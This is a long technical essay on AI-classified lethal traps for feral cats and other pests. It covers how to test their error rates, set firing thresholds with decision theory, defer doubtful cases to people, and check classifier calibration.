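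Catching the animal alive is the best choice when a close look would reveal something that a camera misses. Southern Lakes Sanctuary has fitted a camera to a cage trap for cats. A person at the cage can look for a collar and scan for a microchip, which is a far better test of whether the cat is a pet than any photograph. Someone has to come soon after each catch, however, because the trapped animal is frightened. That is manageable near Queenstown but very expensive in a desert, and it is impossible for lice, since nobody could hold 20,000 a day for inspection.

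Having a person decide earlier in the process costs less, but that person then approves killing a type of animal in a type of situation and never sees the individual animal. This works as long as the animals that turn up resemble those in the trial, but rare visitors may not.

People can do the killing and still use software to find the animals. The Great Barrier Reef Foundation's *Expanding our toolkit in the fight against crown-of-thorns starfish* describes tests of AI robotics that map outbreaks so that control crews know where to go. The machine does the searching, which is most of the work, and a diver decides whether to kill each starfish. The drawback is that the crews limit how fast starfish can be killed, and the reef is about 2,300 kilometres long, with many places for starfish to hide.

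Choosing not to automate makes sense when the alternative is a diver or hunter who looks before killing, but not when it is a cruder trap. The ordinary AT220 has no classifier and kills whatever sets it off, so removing the software from the AI version would remove the check that protects kea without putting a person back in charge.

Where in the process a person should decide depends on the stakes, whether the animal will stay long enough for that, and what method people would otherwise use. The table uses the ratings that count only mistakes. Someone who also counts the target's death should want a more senior person to make the release decision.

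| Stakes of a mistake | Where a person should decide | If the animal will not wait | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, such as lice on farmed salmon | At release, then by inspecting samples | No change | Regular sampling |
| Low to medium, such as rats in a reserve with common birds | At release, after a disarmed trial on the site, then by checking photographs of the kills every few days | No change | Weeks of trial, then a little time each week |
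| High, such as cats near houses | Before each kill, with the animal held | Catch it alive | A prompt visit to every capture |
| Very high, such as a pest that resembles a threatened species | Before each kill, by someone who can tell the two species apart | Catch it alive if the threatened species can stand being held; otherwise do not let a machine kill | A skilled person at every kill |

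## Measuring the classifier's mistakes before and during lethal use

Anyone who arms a trap needs an estimate of how often it will shoot the wrong animal. They can get one without harming any animals by running the trap without poison where they plan to use it and checking what it would have shot.

Robley, Woodford and colleagues (2022), in *Factors affecting the use of feral cat control tools*, tested the Felixer this way at four sites in Victoria. They put eight traps at each of three sites and four at the other, along tracks that cats, foxes and other animals were likely to use, and left them there for 16 to 33 days. They checked all the images and counted the hits, false negatives, false positives and correct passes. Their photographs of animals that triggered the traps by mistake include a red-necked wallaby, a superb lyrebird, a hare and a wombat.

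The test trap should have the same software, setting and ground in front of it as the trap that people later arm. A better camera nearby also helps. In the forests of Western Australia, Wayne and colleagues put two ordinary wildlife cameras beside each trap because the trap's own pictures were often too poor to show the species. Even so, they could not identify the animal in about a tenth of the detections. They left those detections out of their error rates, which probably makes the rates slightly too high, since most of the unidentified animals were small non-targets.

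Testers can also choose sites that are likely to reveal the classifier's mistakes. Around Dryandra, the Peel-Harvey Catchment Council (2023) tested traps on farmland as well as in the reserve to photograph as many species as possible. Wayne and colleagues ran one short test at Yackelup to get many tammar wallabies in front of the traps, because they thought tammars were the animals the software was most likely to mistake for cats.

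A disarmed test can overstate how well a trap will recognise cats once it is armed. In conservative mode, the forest traps labelled 52% of passing cats as targets while disarmed, but only 31% when armed. One likely reason is that an easily recognised cat can pass a disarmed trap many times, but an armed trap kills it, leaving the cats that are harder to recognise.

### What the 0.5% rule counts

The national guidance in *Feral cat management tool* forbids poison if, after the minimum of two weeks in photo-only mode, "greater than 0.5% off-target species have been incorrectly identified as targets". Read literally, that is a percentage of species, so a trap that made a single mistake at a site with 50 species would fail with 2%. It makes more sense as a percentage of passes, which is how Wayne and colleagues applied the pesticide regulator's 2023 criteria. The guidance is only a summary, and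 users have to follow the cartridge label and their state's law, so they should check there how to calculate the percentage.

Some states add their own checks before a user can get the poison. As of July 2023, Western Australia required users to run the Felixer in photo-only mode for four weeks and send the results to a risk assessor before they could buy the poison, according to WAFCWG's *Felixer grooming traps*, a guide from the state's feral cat working group. NSW EPA's *Pesticide Control (1080 Felixer Cartridge) Order 2022* sets no error limit of its own, but it requires an authorised officer to assess the risk at the site before handing over any cartridges.

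The national criteria also exempt some species, and at Central Perup, one of the forest areas, the traps met the limit only because of these exemptions. The disarmed traps there made 18 mistakes in 1,955 non-target passes, or 0.92%, which is over the limit. Sixteen of the mistakes involved woylies and western grey kangaroos, which Wayne and colleagues treated as exempt. That left two mistakes, or 0.10%.

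Exempting woylies is reasonable because they tolerate 1080 well, but Wayne and colleagues still counted the exempt animals in the total number of passes. Across all their disarmed tests in standard mode, that gives 4 mistakes in 2,088 passes, or 0.19%. Without the exempt animals, the rate is 4 in 1,005, or 0.40%. Both rates are under the limit, but at a site with many woylies, including them in the total could hide a serious problem with wallabies.

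### How many passes are enough

An error percentage alone means little when few animals have passed the traps. In a fenced sanctuary in the same region, the traps mislabelled one tammar in 211 passes, or 0.47%. With twelve fewer passes, that one mistake would have put the error rate over the limit.

If a trap mislabels 0.5% of non-targets, the chance that it gets any one of them right is 0.995, and the chance that it gets *n* in a row right is 0.995 to the power of *n*. That falls below 5% when *n* reaches 598. So if about 600 non-targets pass without a mistake, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is under 0.5%. When a test records no mistakes, three divided by the number of passes gives roughly the highest error rate that is still plausible.

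Each mistake makes the necessary test longer.

| Mistakes during the test | Non-target passes needed to show a rate under 0.5% |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 600 |
| 1 | about 950 |
| 2 | about 1,260 |
| 3 | about 1,550 |

Two weeks can fall far short of this. At Sturt, according to Pedler and colleagues' counts, each trap photographed about two identifiable non-target animals a night, more than half of them mice and other small rodents. At that rate, one trap would photograph about 28 animals in two weeks. A trap with a true error rate of 2%, four times the limit, would have a better than even chance of making no mistakes in 28 passes. A single trap would need almost ten months to reach 600 passes, and nine traps would need about a month.

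Animals came past more often at Central Perup, where eight traps would have recorded roughly 410 non-targets in two weeks and 820 in four. A regulator could require a set number of passes and let the time vary with the site.

The earlier trial in a fenced desert paddock did have enough passes, at least by count. It recorded no mistakes with 1,024 "non-target objects", as the science news site Scimex called them. By the shortcut, that rules out error rates above about 0.3%. Counting only the wild animals among them rules out only rates above 0.5% or 0.6%.

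These calculations assume that the passes are independent, but they usually aren't. If the same wallaby hops past a hundred times, the tester learns little about other wallabies. The figure of 600 is therefore a minimum.

Counting how often people pass a trap without being misidentified cannot show that it is safe enough around them. The traps at Sturt and in the western forests recorded people 927 times in total and never labelled one as a target. The true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about one in 300, and it would take 30,000 passes without an error to lower that limit to one in 10,000. An automatic feeder in an Arkansas trial did make this kind of mistake, identifying a researcher as a deer. Protection for people therefore has to come mainly from a separate safeguard, such as the high beam that stops the Felixer from firing at anything tall. Testers then need to check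 that the beam works for people who are crouching, crawling or very small.

### Why 99.93% can mean one wrong shot in 28

Pedler and colleagues report that the traps at Sturt had a "target specificity" of 99.93%, which is 100% minus the false positive rate. In the same trial, 11 of the 304 shots were wrong, or about one in 28. Both figures are correct. They differ because specificity compares the mistakes with everything that went past, including 2,389 vehicles and 3,527 detections with no obvious animal, whereas precision compares the correct shots with all shots.

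The two measures differed most inside the fenced haven at Sturt. The traps there recorded 1,894 non-target passes and fired at one bilby, so their specificity was 99.95%, slightly better than in the trial as a whole. Their only other shot was at the cat they were there to kill, so half their shots were wrong. The share was this high because the haven had hardly any target animals.

By the same arithmetic, the 0.5% limit looks generous. If the traps at Sturt had only just met it, they would have fired at non-targets about 81 times while hitting 293 cats and foxes, so more than one shot in five would have been wrong. Precision also falls as a programme succeeds and targets become rarer. With a tenth as many cats and foxes and everything else unchanged, the traps at their actual error rate would have made about 29 hits and the same 11 mistakes.

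A manager should therefore estimate the number of misfires and hits at the site, as well as checking the percentage. A poor ratio of hits to misfires isn't always a reason to stop. The last cat in a haven can do so much damage that killing it may justify some risk to a few kangaroos that tolerate the poison well, though probably not to the bilbies the haven exists to protect.

### Rare species

An average error rate over all passes mostly reflects the species that visit most often. The table shows the error rate at Sturt, recalculated from Pedler and colleagues' published species counts with both settings combined.

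| Passes included | Wrong shots | Passes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All non-targets, including vehicles and debris | 11 | 16,277 | 0.07% |
| Identified animals | 10 | 9,413 | 0.11% |
| Identified animals except small rodents | 10 | 3,894 | 0.26% |
| Kangaroos | 9 | 1,378 | 0.65% |
| Bilbies | 1 | 164 | 0.61% |

Mice are far too small to reach the beams that trigger a shot, so thousands of them add almost nothing to the evidence. The kangaroo rate is nine times the headline rate and above the 0.5% limit. The bilby rate may also be above the limit, but one shot in 164 passes is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.02% to just over 3%.

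*Felixer™ grooming trap trials for conservation in the jarrah forest* (Wayne, Maxwell and colleagues, 2023), a two-page summary of the forest results, gives an error rate of 0.7% for standard mode but leaves out the counts by species. The full report shows that the disarmed traps in that mode mislabelled 3 of 96 tammars and 1 of only 7 western brush wallabies.

Wayne and colleagues wanted at least 100 passes by numbats, which are small endangered marsupials, before they judged the trap safe for them. At Perth Zoo, captive numbats walked past two traps 793 times in under a week, and the traps made no mistakes. In the forest, the traps recorded only 75 numbats in more than 3,700 working trap-nights, so reaching 100 there would have taken about 5,000 trap-nights.

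The zoo test was a good solution, but it used only conservative mode, and many of the passes presumably came from the same few numbats. The researchers later armed the traps at Central Perup in standard mode. In that mode, the traps recorded 31 numbats in all and classified none as a target, but 31 is too few to rule out an error rate as high as 9%.

If nobody can test a disarmed trap on enough animals of a rare species, the classifier's error rate for that species is unknown, even if its average error rate is low. The manager then has to rely on another safeguard, such as the species' tolerance of the poison, or keep the traps away from where it lives.

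### New sites and new software

A test result applies to one version of the software in one place. At Yackelup, the disarmed traps mislabelled 1.5% of non-targets, three times the limit, even without counting mistakes on the exempt species. At Central Perup, the same model on the same setting mislabelled 0.10%. Each figure comes from only two mistakes, so the size of the gap is very uncertain, but the researchers had chosen Yackelup for its tammars and had feared a result like this.

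A site can also change after the test. Heavy rain in the Victorian mountains washed out the ground around one of the traps Robley and colleagues were testing and misaligned its sensors. The smoothed track at Sturt was another such change. After any change like these, someone should level the trap, disarm it and monitor its labels for a few nights.

Software updates can change a trap's behaviour just as much. In earlier trials elsewhere in Australia, Felixers labelled between 47% and 82% of passing cats as targets. At Sturt, the laser models labelled between 20% and 43%, and Pedler and colleagues suspect that updates had made the software more cautious. More cautious software was safer for the kangaroos, but another update could make it less cautious without changing how the trap looks.

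Retesting fully after every update would be slow. The Sturt trial had eleven upgrades, and an average of about 780 identifiable non-target animals passed the traps between upgrades. Waiting for 600 clean passes each time would have kept the traps disarmed for three quarters of the trial. As a quicker first check, the manufacturer can run the new software on stored pictures and sensor readings, especially those from past mistakes. This should show whether old mistakes have come back, but not how the software will treat an animal that isn't in the archive, so a shorter disarmed period at each site is still worthwhile.

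Evidence about a new version builds up slowly. The camera model had no misfires in 601 trap-nights at Sturt, but the older models' rate, 11 misfires in 4,723 trap-nights, predicts only about 1.4 in that time. A trap no better than the older models would therefore have had about a one in four chance of no misfires. Showing with 95% confidence that the new model is better would take about 1,300 trap-nights without a misfire.

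These figures are approximate because the paper's trap-nights don't add up. The counts for the three models come to 5,324, but the stated total is 4,642. The counts by model may include nights when a trap wasn't working. If all 682 extra nights belonged to the older models, the chance of a clean record by luck would be about one in five, which wouldn't change the conclusion.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

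Once a trap is armed, the evidence about its mistakes comes from real misfires. Each misfire is easy to explain away on its own, so the manager should decide before arming the trap how many would be too many.

If 200 non-targets pass a group of armed traps each month and the error rate is 0.5%, the traps would wrongly fire about once a month on average, but some months would be worse by chance. The Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare, independent events occur, gives the probability of a worse month.

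| Misfires in one month | Chance of at least this many if the average is one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 63% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 8% |
| 4 | 2% |

The manager could therefore disarm every trap in the group at the fourth misfire in a month. Traps performing as expected would trigger this rule by chance only about once every four years.

The rule quickly detects a large rise in misfires but is slow to detect a modest one. If the rate doubled to two a month, the count would reach four in only about one month out of seven, and by then the traps would have misfired on about 14 animals. Adding a limit of twelve misfires in six months helps. At the tolerated rate, the count would also reach that limit about 2% of the time, but at double the rate it would do so more than half the time.

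A count of misfires treats all victims alike, but some victims call for a stricter rule. One shot at a person, a pet or an animal from a threatened species is enough reason to disarm the traps until someone has found the cause. Inside a haven, a cat can go on killing while the traps are off, so staff need another method ready, such as cage traps or a shooter. Before rearming the traps, staff should run a new test of the corrected version with the traps disarmed.

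### What to record, and how soon to look

A stopping rule depends on somebody knowing what the traps have shot. Besides the photograph, time and place, the Felixer stores each animal's speed, its angle and other measurements. To calculate error rates and trace a mistake to its cause, the people running the trap also need to record:

- the software version, the setting and whether the trap held poison;
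- every non-target that passed, by species, including those the trap ignored;
- a person's identification of each animal shot, and what happened to it if anyone knows;
- the nights when the trap was not working;
- any change to the trap's position or the ground in front of it;
- when somebody last looked at the pictures.

The NSW EPA order requires users to record where each trap is, but not what the trap shoots.

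A second camera is useful here too. When the armed traps in the western forests fired at four woylies, pictures from the traps and the cameras beside them showed that the gel had touched only the animals' tails. Without pictures, a manager would seldom learn what had happened to an animal. The collared cats that died at Sturt were 230 to 700 metres from the trap, and a poisoned wallaby without a collar could easily never be found.

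The traps at Sturt took about 580 pictures a month in total, which a person could check in an hour and a half at ten seconds each. The delay comes from collecting the pictures, because the traps saved their data to USB drives that someone had to retrieve. Suppose a fault makes a trap misfire every three days. If the pictures arrive daily, a manager can disarm the trap at the fourth misfire, within two weeks. With monthly visits, the trap will have shot about ten animals before anyone checks. With annual checks, like those planned for New Zealand's Heaphy Track, nobody may notice for a year.

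In the meantime, the number of cartridges limits the damage. *Feral cat management tool* mentions an exception to the usual limit of ten for places where monthly servicing is impractical, so the traps that people visit least may carry the most poison. A manager who has just moved or updated a trap could load only two or three cartridges and return sooner. This works only if the trap stops when it runs out, which the traps at Sturt did not do.

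Checking for mistakes also requires a working camera. In the western forests, a software fault disabled the infrared flash, so the traps' pictures showed nothing on 83 trap-nights. A laser model doesn't need light to identify an animal, so it could presumably have kept firing in the dark. The software should disarm a trap whenever its camera stops producing usable pictures.

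## Setting the firing threshold and choosing which cases a person sees

A photo-only test shows how often a trap is wrong, but someone still has to set the threshold, the confidence score at which the trap fires. Lowering it kills more cats but also more wallabies. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, provides a rule for setting the threshold and a similar rule for choosing which cases to refer to a person.

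### Firing without asking

Let *B* be the benefit of a correct kill, *C* the harm of a wrong one, and *p* the probability that the animal in front of the trap is a target. Not firing has a value of zero.

1. Firing gains *B* with probability *p* and costs *C* with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected value is *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*.
2. Firing is better than not firing when that value is above zero, so when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*.
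3. Solving for *p* gives *p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*).

| Cost of a wrong kill | Fire only if *p* is above | Chance of a wrong kill at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the benefit of a correct one | 0.50 | 1 in 2 |
| 10 times the benefit | 0.909 | 1 in 11 |
| 99 times the benefit | 0.99 | 1 in 100 |

Only the ratio of *C* to *B* matters, so nobody has to value a bilby in dollars. The stakes rating supplies the inputs to both numbers. Someone who counts the cat's own death as a harm should subtract it from *B*. If that halves *B*, and the harm from a wrong kill is 10 times the original benefit, the threshold rises from 0.909 to 0.952; if it leaves no benefit, the trap should never fire.

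A single *C* is too crude when killing some species by mistake is much worse than killing others. Suppose shooting a cat is worth 1, a kangaroo −5 and a bilby −200. If an animal is 97% likely to be a cat and 3% likely to be a kangaroo, the expected value of firing is 0.97 − 0.15 = 0.82. If it is 97% likely to be a cat, 2% a kangaroo and 1% a bilby, the expected value is 0.97 − 0.10 − 2.00 = −1.13. The trap should fire only in the first case, even though a cat is equally likely in both.

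The rule applies to the least certain shots a machine takes, which can be bad even when the average shot is good. At Sturt, 293 of the 304 shots were at cats or foxes. On average, those shots were worth taking even if a wrong one did 26 times as much harm as a correct one did good. But the shots that the looser, standard setting added were worse than average. For every 100 cats that passed the laser traps, about 120 kangaroos did. The conservative setting would have fired at about 20 of those cats and 0.5 of the kangaroos, and the standard setting at about 40 and 2.7. The standard setting therefore added about nine cats for each extra kangaroo, so it was worth using only if shooting a kangaroo did less than nine times as much harm as shooting a cat did good. The kangaroo figures come from nine shots, so the true ratio could easily be half or double that.

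Managers of the laser model have to reason in this way because they can choose only between two settings.

### Asking a person

Referral means passing an uncertain case to a person instead of letting the machine decide. Suppose each referral costs *c*, and the person wrongly approves a share *m* of non-targets and wrongly refuses a share *k* of targets. The expected value of referring an animal is then *p*(1 − *k*)*B* − (1 − *p*)*mC* − *c*. Comparing this with the value of firing shows that referral is better when

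(1 − *p*)(1 − *m*)*C* > *pkB* + *c*.

The left side is the harm the person prevents, and the right side is the benefit lost when the person blocks correct kills, plus the cost of asking. Referral must also be better than not firing, which requires *p*(1 − *k*)*B* > (1 − *p*)*mC* + *c*.

Suppose a correct kill has a value of 1, a wrong kill −100 and a review −0.2. The reviewer approves 30% of non-targets and refuses 5% of targets. The first inequality becomes 70(1 − *p*) > 0.05*p* + 0.2, which holds when *p* is below about 0.996. The second holds when *p* is above about 0.976. The machine should act alone only above 0.996, refer animals between 0.976 and 0.996, and spare those below 0.976.

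| Probability of a target | Value of firing | Value of referring | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | −4.05 | −0.80 | Do not fire |
| 0.98 | −1.02 | 0.13 | Refer |
| 0.995 | 0.50 | 0.60 | Refer |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.72 | Fire |

Without a reviewer, the firing threshold would be 0.990. The reviewer therefore prevents some wrong kills at scores between 0.990 and 0.996, and allows some correct kills at scores between 0.976 and 0.990 that the machine would not make alone.

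A worse reviewer shrinks the band of cases worth referring. The next table changes only the share of non-targets that the reviewer wrongly approves.

| Non-targets wrongly approved | Do not fire below | Machine fires alone above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.211 | 0.998 |
| 10% | 0.932 | 0.997 |
| 30% | 0.976 | 0.996 |
| 60% | 0.988 | 0.994 |
| 75% or more | 0.990 | 0.990 |

In the last row there is no band, so asking the reviewer wastes money. In general, no case is worth referring unless (1 − *k* − *m*) × *BC*/(*B* + *C*) is greater than *c*.

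In the right-hand column, the machine gets more freedom as the reviewer gets worse, because the formula compares the machine only with the available reviewer. A manager who finds that a reviewer approves 60% of non-targets should look for a better reviewer before lowering the threshold.

The burden of a review matters just as much. In the worked example, referral stops being worthwhile once that burden exceeds about 0.64 of the benefit of a correct kill. A review is never worth more than one correct kill, however bad a wrong kill would be, because the machine can avoid the wrong kill by not firing. If a ranger has to drive for hours to look at a caged animal, it may be better to set the device so that doubtful animals never enter the cage.

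Referral also needs an animal that will wait, so it is seldom an option for the Felixer.

### From rejecting cases to deferring to people

In 1970, long before AI traps, the computer scientist C. K. Chow worked out how many errors a recognition system could avoid by rejecting doubtful inputs. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out his rule for two categories. Each error carries a penalty of 1 and each rejection a penalty of *c*, so the system should reject a case when the probability of the first category is between *c* and 1 − *c*. If *c* is 0.2, it rejects cases where that probability is between 0.2 and 0.8. The referral formula gives the same band if *B* and *C* both equal 1 and the reviewer never makes a mistake.

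The probability estimate doesn't have to be exact, but it does have to fall on the correct side of the threshold. With the threshold at 0.8, estimates of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites earlier work in which Chow's rule performed poorly when the probability estimates were badly wrong. That work proposed separate thresholds for different categories.

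Sometimes people cannot agree on how serious each kind of error is. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) proposes limiting the share of cases that the software may decline to classify. This would suit a ranger who has time to review only 20 pictures a day, but the ranger's schedule would then determine how much risk the animals face.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes ambiguity and novelty as two reasons for software to reject a case. A case is ambiguous if the available information fits more than one category, as when a tammar wallaby breaks the beams at a cat's pace. It is novel if it is very different from anything in the training data, as a koala was for a trap developed in the desert. A firing threshold handles ambiguous cases better than novel ones, because software can give a high score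 to an animal unlike any in its training data.

Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every rejection, regardless of how well the person receiving the case can judge it. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed "learning to defer", in which the software also takes account of the person's strengths and weaknesses. For example, software that is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment should normally pass such cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the software should decide despite its uncertainty. They proved that the older method is the special case in which the person's expected error is the same for every input.

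In the standard version, the software defers whenever the person is at least as likely as the software to be right. That treats all errors as equally bad, so the rule for a trap would also need *B* and *C*. Consulting the person may also carry a fee. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), which deals with numerical predictions, asking an expert is worthwhile only when it is expected to reduce error by more than the fee.

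The person must also be better than the classifier at judging the particular case. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) recommends deferring when a case is ambiguous in a way that favours the expert. A reviewer who sees only the trap's photograph of a cat beside a farm shed has no such advantage, but someone who has the cat in a cage does. A manager should therefore measure *m* and *k* on the kind of case the reviewer will receive, because a person who is excellent at telling cats from kangaroos in daylight may be poor at judging the blurred night pictures that the software refers.

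A reviewer's accuracy can also change during the day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 83% of healthy cases in the early morning but 72% in the late morning. If a wildlife reviewer's wrong approvals rose by the same amount, from 17% to 28%, the referral band in the worked example would shrink from 0.959–0.997 to 0.974–0.997. Mou and colleagues built a system that tracks the expert's recent accuracy and defers less when it is low. It made better decisions than standard methods, though they tested it on simulated experts. It also needs feedback on whether the expert was right, which could take weeks to get when the case is an animal in a forest.

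### Trials on wildlife pictures

Researchers who sort wildlife pictures call this selective classification. The software labels the cases it is confident about and leaves the others to people.

*Resolve, Clear, or Defer* (Potlapally, Brunda Yogananda and colleagues, 2026) describes software that compares each new picture with pictures that experts have already labelled. If more than two thirds of the closest matches agree, and the picture is similar enough to them, the software labels the animal. It can also discard the picture as background, and it defers the remaining cases. On one camera-trap collection, 7.2% of its automatic decisions were wrong. When the researchers made it decide the deferred cases too, the error rate doubled to 14.4%, while the share of pictures that needed an expert fell from 20% to 7%.

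This is good evidence that the software left the harder cases for people, but the study didn't test whether those people would have judged them correctly, because the researchers took the experts' answers from existing labels. An error rate of 7.2% is also far too high for poisoning animals. At that rate, killing would be worthwhile on average only if a wrong kill did less than 13 times as much harm as a correct kill did good.

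A classifier can also reach high accuracy on the cases it accepts by avoiding a particular group. Markoff, Praschl and colleagues (2026), in *Oh Deer, How Should I Handle This?*, used drone pictures to pick out adult male red deer. Their best simple classifier was right on 95.4% of all the pictures. When it skipped those with a score between 0.35 and 0.65, it was right on 98.9% of the remaining 75.3%. But it skipped 45.9% of the males and only 21.2% of the females and young. In a trap, a similar imbalance could send most of the lookalikes of one native species to a reviewer. The manager might want that, but couldn't tell from the overall accuracy that it was happening.

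More worryingly, the same trial included many deer whose sex three people with training in ecology had been unable to determine. The software abstained on only 12.5% of those pictures and gave a confident answer for the rest. One remedy is to collect more evidence about each animal. The follow-up, *When One Modality Is Not Enough* (2026), bases the decision to abstain on an animal's whole track through the video instead of single frames. A trap could likewise combine several pictures, although the classifier may make the same mistake on all of them if they are taken a fraction of a second apart.

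### Why a score of 0.99 may not mean 99%

The formulas need a probability, but a classifier produces a score between 0 and 1. The classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that it correctly labels about 80 of every 100 pictures with a score of 0.8. Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They group pictures with similar scores, find the gap between the average score and the accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

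Dussert, Chamaillé-Jammes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond accuracy*, tested five kinds of camera-trap classifier on pictures from the Pyrenees, the Alps and Portugal. On the Portuguese pictures, the best model had a calibration error of 2.4%, while a lightweight model of the type that could run inside a camera trap had an error of 34%. Most of the models were overconfident. This matters for armed traps because a device in the desert may have to use a small model.

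A common correction is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs by a number, the temperature, before turning them into scores. A temperature above 1 lowers the top score without changing which label comes first. N'gadi, Laviale and colleagues (2026), in *On the Benefits of Uncertainty Estimation for Species Classification*, used a temperature of 2.12 for software that identifies diatoms, microscopic algae that indicate water quality. This cut the calibration error from 11.7% to 5.5%. They then set a threshold of 0.934, so the software labeled 66.2% of the specimens and sent the rest, including many rare kinds, to experts.

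If a classifier that only separates cats from everything else needed the same temperature, a raw score of 0.99 would become about 0.90. A manager relying on the raw score would find the shot acceptable if a wrong kill were up to 99 times as bad as a correct kill was good. With the corrected score, the shot would be acceptable only if a wrong kill were less than about nine times as bad.

A classifier can also be underconfident. *DeepForestVisionV2* (2026), a model for African tropical forests, was right more often than its scores suggested, with a calibration error of 17%. In an armed trap, this would mean fewer misfires than expected but also more missed cats. The paper advises using new pictures to correct the scores before relying on those scores for automatic alarms.

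A classifier's scores can be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated in some ranges. *Multimodal Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Animal Species Recognition in Camera Trap Images* (Fabian, Miao and colleagues, 2023) reports that a conventional classifier had an average calibration error of only 3%, but in its worst group of scores, confidence and accuracy differed by 39 percentage points. A trap's manager mainly needs to know how well calibrated the scores are near the threshold.

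High scores on familiar pictures prove little about how a model handles unfamiliar animals. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) reports average scores of 0.95 to 0.99 for all 31 categories, but only on the model's own dataset, and warns that a detector "can be confidently wrong". In *Iterative Human and Automated Identification of Wildlife Images* (2021), Miao, Liu and colleagues trained software on pictures from Gorongosa National Park in Mozambique, leaving out 14 categories. Ordinary scores flagged only 59.3% of the pictures from those categories as uncertain, while a method trained to notice unfamiliar animals flagged 90.1%. When wild dogs and leopards later returned to the park, this method flagged 24 of 29 pictures of them. It would have treated the animals in the other five as familiar species, so an animal could be killed by mistake if one of those species were a target.

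The probability that a score represents also depends on how common the target is. Suppose someone trains a calibrated classifier on equal numbers of cats and other animals. If only one passing animal in 20 is a cat, an animal that scores 0.99 has about an 84% chance of being a cat. Inside the fenced haven at Sturt, where the traps recorded 1,894 non-target passes and one cat, the chance would be about 5%. A manager can correct for this with a rough count of the animals at the site, if the software shows its scores.

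A threshold tuned in one place may also do badly elsewhere. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) tuned thresholds for British wildlife on one set of pictures and applied them to new pictures. Results for cats improved, but the average share of each species that the model found fell from 87% to 81%.

All this makes the third decimal place in the worked example doubtful. To show with 95% confidence that animals scoring near the threshold are targets at least 99% of the time, a tester would need to check about 300 of them and find no mistakes. To show 99.6%, the tester would need about 750. The traps at Sturt fired only 304 times in 30 months. A manager who calculates a threshold of 0.996 should therefore treat it as a reason to be extremely cautious, and then test what the machine does at that setting.

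### Harms that may not be tradeable

At a ratio of 99 to 1, the formula allows one wrong kill for every 99 correct ones. Many people would object that killing 99 cats does not benefit the wallaby killed by mistake. Others would accept this tradeoff if the animal wrongly killed were a wallaby, but not if the victim were a child or the last breeding female of a species.

One way to express this objection is to make *C* infinite. The threshold then becomes 1, which no calibrated classifier reaches, so the machine may never fire where such a victim could appear. The usual reply is that leaving cats alone can also cause an irreversible loss if they wipe out a native population, so a manager who refused to accept any chance of such a loss would have no permissible option. This reply is strong against someone who cares only about outcomes, but weaker against someone who thinks that killing an animal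 is worse than failing to save one.

It is better to exclude some harms from the calculation. A manager can keep traps away from houses, fit a sensor that blocks any shot at a person, and refuse to arm a trap near a tiny population of a species that the poison could kill. The formula then applies only to the remaining risks. These limits prevent anyone from accepting a higher risk to a child in order to kill more cats, though they don't reduce the risk to zero.

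Wildlife managers can also put a penalty on the risk to a whole population. *Bayesian decision theory for wildlife management under uncertainty* (Gimenez, Keller and Milleret, 2026) does this for wolves in France, where the authorities set a yearly limit on how many wolves people may shoot. Bayesian decision theory means using evidence to estimate how probable each outcome is, giving each outcome a value, and choosing the action with the best average value. The firing rule is a very simple case of this.

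In their wolf example, each wolf removed brings a net benefit of 0.25, and the penalty is 100 times the probability that the population will fall below 900. A rise of one percentage point in that probability therefore cancels the benefit of removing four wolves. They simulate the next year's population many times for each possible limit and pick the limit with the highest value. A similar penalty for bilbies would give each misfire more weight as the population approached the danger level, whereas a fixed *C* gives the first death and the twentieth the same weight. The best limit for wolves still carries some risk, so this method won't satisfy someone who thinks no benefit can justify risking the loss of a population.

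### Who chooses *B* and *C*

Data about cats cannot show how many cats are worth one bilby. Gimenez and colleagues make the same point about wolves. The penalty and the minimum population express what managers want, and people with different values can reach different decisions from the same evidence. Gimenez and colleagues chose their numbers as illustrations, without involving the managers who would have to use them.

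Every threshold implies a ratio of *C* to *B*, even if nobody has thought about it, because a threshold *t* is right only if *C*/*B* equals *t*/(1 − *t*). Setting that ratio is a moral choice, and the formula can disguise it as arithmetic if an engineer picks the numbers and nobody else sees them. If the scores were true probabilities, the 80% threshold that Southern Lakes Sanctuary uses for its AT220 traps would mean that a wrong kill is four times as bad as a correct one is good. The Multi-trap's usual 95% would mean 19 times, even before counting its requirement for three identifications. The sanctuary surely doesn't think killing a kea is only four times as bad as killing a rat is good. It relies on its test with captive kea, which is better evidence of the risk to them than the threshold is.

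Writing the ratio down at least gives people something definite to argue about. The person who makes the release decision should choose the ratio and sign it, after hearing from those who would bear the losses, such as pet owners. That person should also check whether other ratios would change the decision. If the decision stays the same whether a wrong kill is 20 or 200 times as bad as a correct one is good, the disagreement has no practical effect. If it changes, the decision depends on that value judgement, and the person who signed will have to defend it.

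### Predators that get away

A high firing threshold makes a trap less likely to kill other animals by mistake, but more likely to miss cats, which will go on to eat other animals. At Sturt, the traps did not fire at about three quarters of the cats that passed, though not always because the classifier had low confidence.

The formula already includes this loss, provided that *B* covers the prey that a correct kill saves. Gimenez and colleagues do something similar for muskrats, an invasive species whose burrows weaken Dutch dykes, by counting a loss for every muskrat left alive. A manager who thinks only about misfires will probably set *B* too low and the threshold too high.

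A missed cat may also come back. If there is an even chance that the trap will kill it later, before it does much harm, not firing tonight loses only half of *B*. That justifies a higher threshold, but only if the next picture is likely to be clearer. A cat with an unusual walk or coat may get a low score every time it passes.

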